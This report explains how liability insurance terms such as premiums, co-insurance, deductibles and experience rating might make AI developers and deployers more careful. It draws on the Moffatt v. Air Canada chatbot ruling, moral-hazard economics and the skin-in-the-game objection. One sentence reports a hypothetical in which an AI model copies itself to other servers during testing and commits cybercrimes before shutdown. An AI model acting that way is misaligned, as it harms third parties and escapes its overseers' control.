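# Insurance Premiums and Co-insurance as Incentives for AI Safety, and the "Skin in the Game" Objection

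## What do insurance terms do, and who pays when an AI system causes harm?

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes a fairly small payment now and promises to pay for a larger loss if one occurs. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to others, and without it a liability insurer would have nothing to cover. A company buys liability insurance so that, when it owes someone damages, the insurer pays some or all of the bill.

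Companies that build and use artificial intelligence have this duty too, and some people who work on AI policy hope that insurance could do more than pay claims. An insurer can charge more for a risky system, leave the buyer with part of each loss, or refuse cover, and each of these changes what carelessness costs. Whether that makes AI safer depends on who ends up paying, which depends on the law, the contracts between companies and the terms of the policy. An AI product usually involves two companies: the developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which uses it with its own customers or staff.

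### A wrong answer about a fare

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers lower fares to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about these fares and got the answer that passengers could claim them after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer was wrong, and it linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for the two flights and applied for the refund six days after the first booking. Moffatt exchanged emails with the airline for months without getting it, though an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words".

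Moffatt then went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and disagreed, since the chatbot was part of a website for which Air Canada was responsible. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the other page, because a customer has no way of knowing which part of a company's site to trust. He calculated that the flights should have cost $979.48 and awarded Moffatt $812.02, made up of the $650.88 difference from the fare paid, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

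The small-claims ruling doesn't bind higher courts and is a poor basis for a theory of AI liability. But it shows how an AI system's error ordinarily leads to a payment, which in this case came from the deployer.

### Negligence and strict liability

Moffatt won under a negligence rule, which makes a party pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. The claim was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. If Air Canada had proved that its staff tested the chatbot against the fare rules every week and still missed this error, it might well have won, and Moffatt would have borne the $650.88 loss.

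Strict liability takes away that defence. Whoever causes the harm pays, however careful they were. The rule is a little narrower for products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the claimant must still show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The defect may be the hardest of these to prove for a chatbot whose answers vary from one conversation to the next. Under strict liability, an insurer has to pay for the accidents of careful customers as well as careless ones, and it will price the policy accordingly.

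### Who else could have paid

The victim of a harm bears the loss unless someone else is made to pay. Moffatt recovered money from Air Canada without a lawyer, but it took fifteen months from the first booking to the decision. Many people would not do that for $650, and they bear the losses they don't claim. Deployers can also try to leave losses with the victim by contract, as Air Canada did when it cited the conditions of its tariff, though it never produced the relevant text. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the client.

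One claim of $812 is too small to show how the rest works. Suppose the same wrong answer reaches 1,000 passengers of an imaginary airline and each recovers $800. The airline owes $800,000, and it may first try to recover that money from the company that built the model.

It will probably recover little. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of the Claude models, are a fair example of what a deployer signs. Anthropic provides the model's outputs "as is", with no warranty of accuracy, and the customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a human should review it first. Neither side owes the other for lost profits or other indirect damages, and any other liability is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence or strict product liability. An airline that had paid $30,000 in fees could therefore recover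 at most $30,000 of its $800,000, and Anthropic could argue that it owes nothing because compensation paid to passengers is an indirect loss.

Anthropic offers customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them and pay the judgment when a third party sues. It covers claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property, so it would not cover a wrong statement about fares. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) likewise extend its indemnity for business customers to claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions. It makes some sense for the developer to bear the copyright risk, because it created that risk when it chose the training data. Anthropic's customers must in turn indemnify Anthropic against claims over the data they supply or over uses that break its rules, and the 12-month cap does not apply to these indemnities.

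There are decent reasons for this arrangement. A developer sells the same model to many businesses and cannot know whether a given one will use it to summarise memos or to answer questions about bereavement refunds. The deployer picks the use, sees the customers and decides whether anyone checks the answers. A $30,000 fee also leaves the developer little room to absorb an $800,000 loss whose size depends on the deployer's decisions. But the deployer cannot retrain the model. If the fault lies there, the developer is best placed to fix it but bears almost none of the cost. The deployer bears the cost and can only work around the fault or stop using the product.

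A cap of this kind binds only the companies that agreed to it. The passengers signed no contract with the developer, so in principle they could still sue it directly. Anthropic's terms also require deployers to warn their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. This is in tension with *Moffatt*, where Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of a website against another. But he had no such warning to consider, and a prominent one might have made Moffatt's reliance look less reasonable.

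### The same loss under an insurance policy

Suppose the airline now buys a liability policy, whose price is called the *premium*. The insurer estimates a one-in-twenty chance each year of an event like this one and expects to pay $500,000 if it happens. Its average yearly payout is then $25,000, and adding $15,000 for expenses and profit brings the premium to $40,000. A less careful airline with a one-in-ten chance would pay $65,000. The safer airline therefore saves $25,000 a year, provided the insurer can tell the two apart.

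The *deductible* is a fixed sum that the insured company pays toward each loss before the insurer pays anything. A $50,000 deductible leaves $750,000 of the $800,000 loss.

*Co-insurance* is the fixed percentage of each loss that the insured pays. At 20 percent, the airline pays $150,000 of the remaining $750,000 and the insurer pays $600,000. The word has two other meanings in the trade. It can refer to several insurers sharing one risk, as when one takes 60 percent of a policy and another takes 40. In property insurance, it can also mean a penalty for buying too little cover. If the policy requires an owner to insure a building for $800,000 and the owner insures it for $400,000, the insurer pays only half of the damage from a small fire. In the rest of this report, co-insurance means only the insured's own percentage.

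The *limit* is the most that the policy will pay. A limit of $500,000 reduces the insurer's share from $600,000 to $500,000, and the airline pays the other $100,000. The airline then pays $300,000 in total, made up of the deductible, its co-insurance and the excess over the limit. Policies apply these terms in different orders, but this order gives the following split.

| Size of the loss | The airline pays | The insurer pays |
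|---|---|---|
| $800 | $800 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| $800,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |

On a single claim like Moffatt's, the airline pays everything. On a larger loss, it pays 20% of the part between $50,000 and $675,000 and all of the part above $675,000, at least until it runs out of money and becomes what economists call judgment-proof. This assumes that the policy counts 1,000 identical wrong answers as one loss. If it counts them as separate losses, each $800 claim falls inside the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. Because a chatbot can repeat one mistake all day, this wording may matter more than the co-insurance percentage.

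An *exclusion* removes a kind of loss from cover. If the policy excludes losses arising from the output of an AI system, the table doesn't apply and the airline pays the full $800,000. A *condition of cover* is something the insured must do for the policy to pay. For example, the policy might require an airline employee to check the chatbot's refund answers against the fare rules every month. If the checks stopped in March and the wrong answers went out in June, the insurer can refuse the claim, although courts vary in how strictly they enforce such clauses. Once the airline has signed, it can do nothing about an exclusion, but it can meet the condition by doing the checks each month.

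Finally, *experience rating* bases the premium on past claims. If the insurer raises the airline's premium from $40,000 to $60,000 for three years after paying out, the airline pays an extra $60,000 in total, which returns 12 percent of the $500,000 it received.

The insurer may also pass on part of its share, because insurers buy their own insurance from companies called reinsurers. If this insurer bears the first $200,000 of any payout, its reinsurer pays the other $300,000. Of the $800,000, the airline then bears $300,000, the insurer $200,000 and the reinsurer $300,000, with the developer contributing at most $30,000 towards the airline's part. The passengers are fully compensated. The more of the loss an airline can pass on, the less it may care about preventing it, which economists call moral hazard.

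### The law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It imposes strict liability for defective products, and software now counts as a product. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, and no contract can limit the injured person's claim. A court must presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively hard and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But only people can claim, not companies, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data. Moffatt lost only money, so the directive would not have helped. A manufacturer also avoids liability if it proves that the science of the day could not have revealed the defect, which could be a large loophole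 for AI.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in other claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed them, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Italy has adopted its own rules in a decree in force since 30 September 2026, which gives people harmed by AI a rebuttable presumption of causation and lets them sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

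The United States relies on state tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, which is roughly the defense Air Canada tried. Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills in Congress that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators, but neither is law.

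Supporters of AI insurance want insurers to price the risk, so that an airline with a less reliable chatbot pays $25,000 a year more than a more careful rival. Critics reply that an airline has less reason to prevent an $800,000 loss if it can pass on $500,000 of it, and they want whoever chooses the risk to bear the loss. A third group would rather have an outsider verify that the safeguards exist and work, and thinks this can prevent harm regardless of who pays for it.

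## When does insurance make a firm more careful, and when less?

Many Europeans resisted liability insurance in the nineteenth century as immoral, and the Soviet Union later banned it, as Shavell (2000) recounts in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*. Behind the unease is moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care. According to Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, whether insurance makes a company less careful depends mostly on how much the insurer knows about the company's precautions and on whether the company could have paid the damages itself.

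### A $10 million loss

Suppose a company deploys an AI system that has a 10 percent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm to other people. Spending $300,000 a year on safety work, such as testing each update and having staff check unusual outputs, would cut the chance to 4 percent. Suppose also that the company is strictly liable, so it owes the full $10 million whenever the accident happens. It cares only about its average yearly cost, and insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

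Without the safety work, the expected loss is 10 percent of $10 million, or $1 million a year. With the work, it is $400,000. The work costs $300,000 and cuts the expected loss by $600,000, so a company with no insurance and plenty of money does it. Its expected total cost is then $700,000 a year.

### Full cover at a flat premium

Now suppose the company buys a policy that pays the whole loss, at a premium that stays the same whatever precautions the company takes. This creates moral hazard because the safety work still costs $300,000 but saves the company nothing. The company skips the work, and the chance of an accident goes back to 10 percent.

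An insurer that understands this will charge $1 million a year, which is $300,000 more than the company would pay if it could convince the insurer that it would do the work. Policyholders therefore pay for moral hazard through their premiums and have their own reasons to want a way around it.

One way around it is for the company to keep part of the loss. If it keeps 20 percent, an accident costs it $2 million, and cutting the chance by six percentage points saves it $120,000 on average, less than the $300,000 the work costs. At 50 percent it saves $300,000, so with a flat premium it needs at least 50 percent co-insurance before the work pays for itself. The share needed is the cost of the precaution divided by the expected loss it prevents. If the same work cost $60,000, 10 percent would be enough.

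Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, concludes that when insurers cannot observe care, people who dislike risk will generally buy partial cover and tend to take less care than they should. His 2000 article gives an example in which a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 percent to 7 percent. Someone who insures only $60,000 will take the precaution, because it saves them an expected $1,200 on the $40,000 they have kept. The insurer can then charge $4,200, compared with $10,000 for full cover. Shavell calculates that a moderately cautious buyer with $150,000 would prefer the smaller policy. But he notes that other buyers will find the retained risk too frightening, buy fuller cover and skip a precaution that was worth its cost. A deployer that has to keep $5 million of a loss could easily be one of them, since it presumably bought insurance to avoid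 losses of that size.

Experience rating works much like co-insurance, as long as the company expects to stay in business and can't escape the premium increase by changing insurers. In this example, the increases after an accident would have to total $5 million for the company to do the safety work. The airline's surcharge in the earlier example repaid 12 percent of the payout, which would be far too little here.

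Real buyers don't always choose the partial cover that the theory predicts. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observed that physicians typically carry almost complete malpractice cover. She explained this partly by courts' mistakes about negligence, which lead even careful doctors to want protection, and partly by the fact that an insurer has less reason to fight a claim if the doctor will pay some of it. The second reason should apply to deployers too, and it is a drawback of co-insurance that the arithmetic above leaves out.

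Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, proved that when an insurer can't see precautions, the best accident policy includes a deductible. A deductible alone is best if precautions change only the chance of an accident and not its size, and the insurer is indifferent to risk. The insurer then can't tell from the size of the loss whether the insured was careful, so charging the insured more for a bigger loss exposes it to more risk without giving it more reason to take care. But some safety work limits the damage. A deployer that checks its chatbot's answers every day may catch a wrong one after it has reached fifty customers instead of a thousand, so it makes sense for the deployer's payment to rise with the loss, as it does under co-insurance.

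### When the insurer can see the work

Suppose instead that the insurer can tell whether the company does the safety work and sets the premium accordingly. Full cover costs $1 million without the work and $400,000 with it. The company again saves $600,000 by spending $300,000, so it does the work, as it would without insurance. It pays $700,000 a year in total and no longer risks a $10 million bill.

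In *On Liability and Insurance*, Shavell (1982) first proved the general result that insurance leaves the incentives from liability intact when premiums depend on how careful the firm is. He also proved that banning liability insurance makes things worse overall, even if insurers can't observe care and accidents become more common as a result. Victims receive full damages either way, and a ban only deprives companies of protection they were willing to pay for.

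This conclusion rests on strong assumptions. Companies must be able to pay, courts must set damages equal to the harm, and victims must sue and win. Shavell concedes in the 2000 article that awards for death may be too low to deter properly, and that injurers often escape liability because nobody can identify them or because suing costs too much. If any of these assumptions fails, an increase in accidents is a real loss to people who had no say in the insurance policy, and it is reasonable to worry about moral hazard for its own sake.

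Shavell points out that a condition of cover gives the same incentive whether the insurer checks it in advance or only after a claim. Suppose the deployer pays $400,000 for a policy that requires the safety work. If it skips the work, it pays the premium and faces a 10 percent chance of a $10 million bill, an average cost of $1.4 million a year. Doing the work costs $700,000, so the condition works well if the company can pay the bill.

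The information doesn't have to be perfect. Holmstrom proved that a free signal can improve the contract if it reveals anything about a person's care beyond what the outcome already reveals. Random checks help, and so do investigations made only after something goes badly wrong. In one of his examples, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the owner can tell that the part that failed was outside the repairman's control, the repairman should get more than if it was one he looked after. By the same logic, an insurer has little reason to penalise a deployer for a fault that the developer introduced, unless the deployer was supposed to test for it. But Holmstrom's result doesn't show that a signal is worth paying for, and real audits cost money and are sometimes wrong.

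An insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones harms the careful ones. Suppose it covers equal numbers of deployers that do the safety work and deployers that don't. Instead of charging the careful ones $400,000 and the careless ones $1 million, it charges everyone the average, $700,000. The careful companies then pay $1 million in total, including $300,000 for the safety work, while the careless ones pay $700,000. The careful companies are subsidising their rivals, and they can save $300,000 a year by dropping the work. The research memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* predicts that insurers will often misclassify AI developers in this way, because they will fall back on crude measures such as revenue and sector.

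Which precautions a company takes also depends on what its insurer can check. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, noted that an insurer can verify safety devices cheaply but has much more trouble judging how well a power company trains its nuclear plant operators. According to the memo, AI developers may likewise shift effort toward controls that are easy to display but less relevant to the danger. For example, an insurer can more easily confirm that a deployer has installed a filter than that the employee who reviews flagged outputs reads them. If the premium falls only for the filter, it gives the company no reason to pay for careful reading.

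### Companies that cannot pay

All of this assumed that the deployer could pay $10 million. Now suppose it has only $4 million in assets and no insurance. An accident costs it $4 million, because that is all it has to lose. The safety work saves it six percent of that, or $240,000, so it won't spend $300,000 on the work. Shavell's 1986 paper shows that, in general, a liability larger than a company's assets deters it only as much as a liability equal to its assets. In this example, the company needs $5 million in assets before the work is worthwhile to the company.

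Co-insurance doesn't help here, because the company can't lose more than its $4 million however large a share of the loss it agrees to keep. If the contract makes it keep half, it owes $5 million, which it can't pay in full. So the work can never save it more than $240,000 under co-insurance.

Lack of money also leads companies to take on activities they should avoid. Suppose the AI system earns this company $500,000 a year before counting the cost of accidents. Even with the safety work, the system costs society $700,000 a year, so the company should not run it. But the company bears only 10 percent of $4 million, or $400,000, so it goes ahead.

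If the insurer could observe its work, the company could solve the problem by buying full cover and taking care. But that would cost it $700,000 a year, made up of a $400,000 premium and $300,000 for the safety work, compared with an expected $400,000 if it stayed uninsured and careless. Of the premium, $240,000 would pay for harm to victims that the company would otherwise have left uncompensated. Shavell proved that a company in this position won't buy cover if it cares only about average cost. A company that dislikes risk may buy it, but only if its assets are above a critical level.

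The table gives the yearly averages for the $4 million company, assuming it earns enough to pay the premiums.

| Arrangement | Chance of accident | Cost to the company | Uncompensated harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, no safety work | 10% | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| No insurance, safety work | 4% | $460,000 | $240,000 | $700,000 |
| Full cover, flat premium, no safety work | 10% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
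| Full cover, premium follows care, safety work | 4% | $700,000 | $0 | $700,000 |

This is the case for making insurance compulsory. A law that moved the company from the first row to the last would cost it $300,000 a year and save its victims $600,000. But if the insurer can't observe care, the law moves the company only to the third row, where victims get paid but accidents are as common as before. The law can also make accidents more common. A slightly richer deployer, with $6 million, saves $360,000 by doing the safety work, so it does the work without insurance. If the law forces it to buy full cover at a flat premium, it stops doing the work, and the chance of an accident rises from 4 percent to 10 percent. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes more generally that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe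 it and to weaken care when they can't.

The threat of a refused claim also gives a poor company less reason to be careful than it gives a solvent one. Suppose the $4 million company has to buy the policy that pays only if it did the safety work. Skipping the work costs it the $400,000 premium plus a 10 percent chance of losing its remaining $3.6 million, for an expected cost of $760,000. Doing the work costs $700,000, so the company still does it, but it saves only $60,000 by doing so, compared with $700,000 for the solvent company. If it skips the work anyway and has an accident, the insurer refuses to pay and the victims share $3.6 million for a $10 million loss. An insurer that checks the work beforehand avoids this outcome.

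In Shavell's theory, the liability rule also matters. Under negligence, the $4 million company owes nothing if it does the safety work and the court treats that work as reasonable care. Skipping the work has an expected cost of $400,000, more than the $300,000 the work costs, so the company does it. The minimum assets at which a company does the work fall from $5 million to $3 million. But the court must know what reasonable care was for a new kind of system and find out whether the company took it. The work also leaves a 4 percent chance of an accident, and the victims would get nothing.

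If the negligence rule worked perfectly, nobody would want insurance against it, because cover for carelessness would cost the deployer $1 million, while being careful costs $300,000. Shavell attributes the demand for insurance to court errors, momentary lapses and employees whom a company can't fully control. A company with an unpredictable AI system is in a similar position. He expects insurers to exclude deliberate decisions, such as a decision to routinely ignore a safety rule, because obeying the rule costs the company less than insuring against breaking it.

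A company's victims can't collect money it has already spent on safety, so safety costs a little less for a company that might go bankrupt. This lowers the threshold under strict liability from $5 million to $4.8 million, but the $4 million company still skips the work. In some models the effect is strong enough to cause too much precaution, though Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006) argue in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* that this can never happen when precautions reduce only the size of the harm.

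The other complication, which probably matters more, is that bankruptcy also costs the owners their future profits. If those are worth $2 million to the owners of the $4 million company, they have $6 million at stake and will pay for the safety work. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric modeled this in 2017, and the legal scholar Cristian Trout discusses their model in the article described below. In the model, a company that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit may be more careful than it needs to be, while one that mainly fears running out of cash cuts its precautions even further than the judgment-proof argument predicts. An AI start-up with a high valuation and large monthly losses could be in either position.

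### Trout's two steps

These examples concern one company and one insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm across an industry. Trout uses the term *net regulatory effect* for a reduction in harm that remains after accounting for moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and so has an interest in the answer. He states that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research.

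His framework begins with what would keep companies from taking enough care if they had no insurance. Insurance can improve on the uninsured result only where incentives are already faulty, as they are for the $4 million company. The solvent deployer already does the safety work, so the best an insurer can do is avoid reducing its care.

Trout finds many faults besides a lack of assets, including that companies underinvest in safety research that rivals can copy. Suppose a research project costs $3 million and would reduce the expected losses of each of ten developers by $400,000. No developer would pay for it alone, though together they would save $4 million. An insurer that fully covered eight of them would save $3.2 million in claims and might pay for the research itself, if it could keep the savings long enough before competition forced premiums down. An insurer covering two of them would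 save only $800,000 and would not pay for it. Trout admits that such cooperation on safety is the exception among insurers.

Overconfidence is another. If the deployer's founders believe that the chance of an accident is 2 percent, and that the safety work would cut it to 0.8 percent, they expect to save only $120,000 and skip the work. An insurer that knows the true figures would offer them a $600,000 discount for it. But founders who think a policy is worth $200,000 won't pay $400,000 for it, let alone $1 million, so the companies that most need an outside opinion are the least likely to buy insurance. Trout also lists the hope of a government bailout, financial distress, the race for market share, and the temptation to let other firms protect the industry's reputation. He doesn't estimate how large any of these effects are.

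The second part of the framework is whether insurers have the means and motive to correct these faults. Their means include the policy terms already described, inspections, coaching, safety research and lobbying for stricter rules. Trout's shorter article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), gives four motives. Lower risks allow lower premiums, which attract customers. Once an insurer has issued a policy, each loss prevented saves it money. Corporate clients want help managing risk. An insurer that doesn't study its applicants will end up with the riskiest ones.

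Whether these motives are strong enough depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the market is organised. The size of the policy also matters a great deal. If an insurer covers only $1 million of the deployer's $10 million loss, the safety work saves the insurer $60,000 a year, so it won't pay $100,000 for a proper inspection. But such a small policy does little to weaken the deployer's own incentive, since a solvent deployer keeps $9 million of the loss and still does the work. If the insurer covers all $10 million, the work saves it $600,000 a year and the inspection is well worth $100,000, but moral hazard is also at its greatest if the inspection fails.

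Another problem is that insurers care about payouts, which can fall without any reduction in harm. Suppose that $300,000 of legal work would reduce the chance of a successful claim from 10 percent to 3 percent without preventing any accidents. The insurer would prefer this to the safety work, which reduces the chance only to 4 percent. Trout acknowledges the problem and cites cases from cyber insurance in which lawyers kept the findings of outside investigators from the policyholder. He thinks only a change in the law can fix it, and favours disclosure requirements and, for catastrophes, liability without proof of fault.

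Trout is more persuasive when he argues that even crude pricing can do some good. An insurer that ignores a deployer's precautions can still charge by the number of users. If doubling its users would double the deployer's risk and raise its premium from $1 million to $2 million, the deployer may decide not to expand. This limits the amount of risky activity but doesn't reward anyone for doing it more safely.

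### Customers and third parties

Trout expects insurance to reduce harm more when the victims are third parties than when they are customers. Customers can leave, demand a lower price or warn other people, so a company has reasons to avoid harming them even without liability.

Suppose the deployer has full cover at a flat premium, but an accident would also drive away customers worth $6 million, a loss the insurance doesn't cover. The safety work therefore saves the company $360,000, so the company does it despite being insured. Moral hazard has little effect here, and an insurer's supervision wouldn't add much. If the victims never buy from the company, and its customers don't care what happens to them, liability is the only financial pressure. Any weakness in liability then matters more, and an insurer has more to correct. Trout's example of a large third-party accident is an AI model that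 copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

By the same reasoning, insurance can do more damage when the victims are third parties. The company doesn't lose sales by harming them, so lost sales can't limit the moral hazard if the insurer doesn't monitor the company. The distinction between customers and third parties therefore shows where insurance has large effects, but whether those effects are good still depends on the insurer.

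Some customers also probably lack the power Trout's argument requires. Passengers who use an airline's chatbot can't see how often it is wrong, and most won't choose their next flight based on its accuracy. Trout himself reports economic models in which companies take too little care when customers can't judge a product's safety, and others in which competition weakens the effect of reputation. He thinks insurers can help by certifying products. But a chatbot that gives a thousand passengers the wrong fare rule may be closer to a third-party accident than his classification implies.

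### Ben-Shahar and Logue against Abraham and Schwarcz

Legal scholars have long disagreed about how often insurers behave as the theory predicts. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case for insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). In a passage Trout quotes, they compare an insurer to a regulator, because it must judge which safety measures are worthwhile, and to a court, because it must verify harms and decide who caused them. Supporters point to insurers that have enforced private safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money and so has a reason to correct the mistake, which appeals to people who doubt that governments can keep up with a new technology.

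In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied to the claim that insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard, which they call the "regulation thesis". According to Trout's summary of the sceptics' evidence, insurers have failed to control moral hazard or to coordinate with one another, have underpriced cover to win customers, and have sometimes encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information. Some of these failures follow from competition. An insurer that charges the careless deployer its full $1 million may lose it to a rival that asks fewer questions and charges $700,000. If accidents are rare, the rival may not discover its mistake for years.

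The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. According to the memo on mandatory insurance, Ben-Shahar and Logue treat favourable terms as a kind of private safety certificate, but the memo adds that the certificate is useful only if the insurer actually inspects. Trout cites Abraham and Schwarcz for the point that insurance sometimes reduces harm. He also cites them, along with an earlier article by Logue, for the view that compulsory insurance can help with companies that can't pay.

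So the two sides mainly disagree about how many insurers will spend what it takes to tell the $400,000 customer from the $1 million one. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since argued that liability insurers are unlikely to do this for AI safety risks. Trout thinks they could, but he agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers won't do it without help from public policy.

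## What is the "skin in the game" argument against insuring AI risk?

In the earlier $10 million example, the deployer had a 10 percent chance of an accident each year, and an insurer could in principle learn that figure. Nobody has a reliable figure for an AI system that might do enormous damage once in fifty years. The company that built the system can probably estimate the risk better than an outsider, and some critics of insurance fear that it will use this advantage to hide danger if someone else pays for the damage. They want whoever chooses a risk to have "skin in the game", which means bearing a real share of any loss.

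The theory comes from Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare disasters, and the philosopher Constantine Sandis. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue that anyone whose actions might harm others should have to bear some of the damage. They write about bankers, forecasters and politicians, so the case against AI insurance extends their argument.

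### The builder and the inspector

About 3,800 years ago, the Babylonian code of Hammurabi prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. Taleb and Sandis call this the best risk-management rule ever. The builder knows more about the house than the client and can save money on the foundations, where nobody will look. Inspection doesn't solve this, because hiding a weakness is easier than finding one. A builder who will be punished for a collapse has a reason not to create the weakness. Taleb and Sandis accept a financial penalty in place of execution if it is large enough to deter. They also count the loss of reputation and future earnings as exposure.

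An AI developer is in a similar position. It knows which tests it skipped and which worrying results it didn't follow up. It may have little idea how likely a disaster is, but the argument only requires it to know which disasters would cause losses that fall on other people.

### Why hiding a risk pays

Taleb and Sandis model someone who receives a share of the profit in every good period, never gives any of it back, and stops being paid after the first big loss. This person's expected pay is their share of the average profit in a good period, multiplied by the expected number of good periods before the loss, so it doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

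Suppose an executive at an AI company gets 10 percent of each year's profit from a product and leaves after the first losing year. A thoroughly tested product would earn $10 million in 80 percent of years and lose $10 million in the rest. An untested one would earn $10 million in 98 percent of years and cause $600 million in losses, mostly to other people, in the other 2 percent.

| | Tested product | Untested product |
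|---|---|---|
| Average yearly result, counting all harm | $6 million gain | $2.2 million loss |
| Chance of ten years without a loss | 11% | 82% |
| Executive's expected pay over ten years | $3.6 million | $9 million |

The executive expects two and a half times as much money from the product that does more harm than good. And an outsider who saw ten clean years would probably think the untested product was safer. Taleb and Sandis calculate that, for one common pattern of extreme losses, more than 90 percent of results are better than the true average. An insurer that sets premiums from past claims would underestimate the risk in the same way.

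This gets worse if success attracts more money or more users. In their calculations, when each period has a 90 percent chance of going well, letting the amount at risk grow by 30 percent per period raises the expected payoff about eightyfold. Their example is IndyMac, an American mortgage lender whose risks kept growing until it failed in the subprime crisis. An AI product that gains millions of users after each year without a major accident could follow the same path.

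Making the executive pay 10 percent of losses as well would fix this only if the executive could cover that share. The tested product would then be worth $600,000 a year to the executive, while the untested one would cost them $220,000. But 10 percent of $600 million is $60 million, and few executives have that much. If this one has $5 million to lose, the untested product is worth $880,000 a year and is the better choice again. So personal exposure has the same judgment-proof problem as corporate liability, and the problem is worst for the rare, huge losses that Taleb and Sandis care most about.

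### Removing bad risk-takers

Their other claim is that exposure removes people who take bad risks, including those who believe they are being careful. Dangerous drivers eventually crash and stop endangering people, and a bad forecaster who bets their own money eventually goes bankrupt. This effect doesn't depend on anyone responding to incentives, which matters for AI because a founder who is wrong about the danger won't respond to a penalty they never expect to face.

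Insurance can weaken this effect by keeping a careless company in business after a loss, although an insurer can refuse to renew the company's policy. But the effect comes too late for rare disasters. The untested product has an 82 percent chance of surviving ten years, and the company leaves the market only after it has caused $600 million of harm. Removing careless companies works much better for mistakes that happen often and cost little, such as wrong answers about fares.

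### Can anything replace exposure?

Taleb and Sandis conclude that there is "no possible risk management method that can replace skin in the game" when outsiders cannot see the danger and the people who gain from the risk are not those who would bear the loss. Many AI systems meet both conditions. Taleb and Sandis add that exposure to loss is necessary but perhaps not sufficient, citing research by Malmendier and Tate on overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result.

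Their model doesn't establish the strong conclusion. It shows that someone with gains and no losses profits from hiding risk, but it contains no inspector, so it can't show that inspection always fails. That part assumes a builder can fool an inspector, which is plausible but depends on what the inspector is allowed to see and test. Their rule also doesn't forbid sharing losses. They praise the ancient maritime law that made everyone in a venture share the damage, and they ask only that people bear a large enough part. A policy with substantial co-insurance could meet that standard.

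Critics who apply this argument to AI insurance make three separate objections. They say that insurance takes the loss off the company that chose the risk, shields the managers who made the decision, and lets the company present its policy as proof of safety.

### How much of the loss does the company pass on?

The largest AI developers can't pass much of their liability on to insurers. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, cites insurers' estimates that these companies are building up potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to a limit of $50 million. If a developer with that limit caused $10 billion of harm, it would pass on 0.5% of it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest companies would buy billions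 of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

The objection is stronger for a deployer whose worst likely loss is $10 million, because a $50 million policy could cover all of it. Moral hazard then depends on whether the insurer checks the deployer's precautions. The objection would also be stronger for developers if the US government provided the liability backstop that some industry officials want. Taxpayers would bear losses from risks they didn't choose, much as they did for the banks that Taleb and Sandis criticise.

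### The insurer's own exposure

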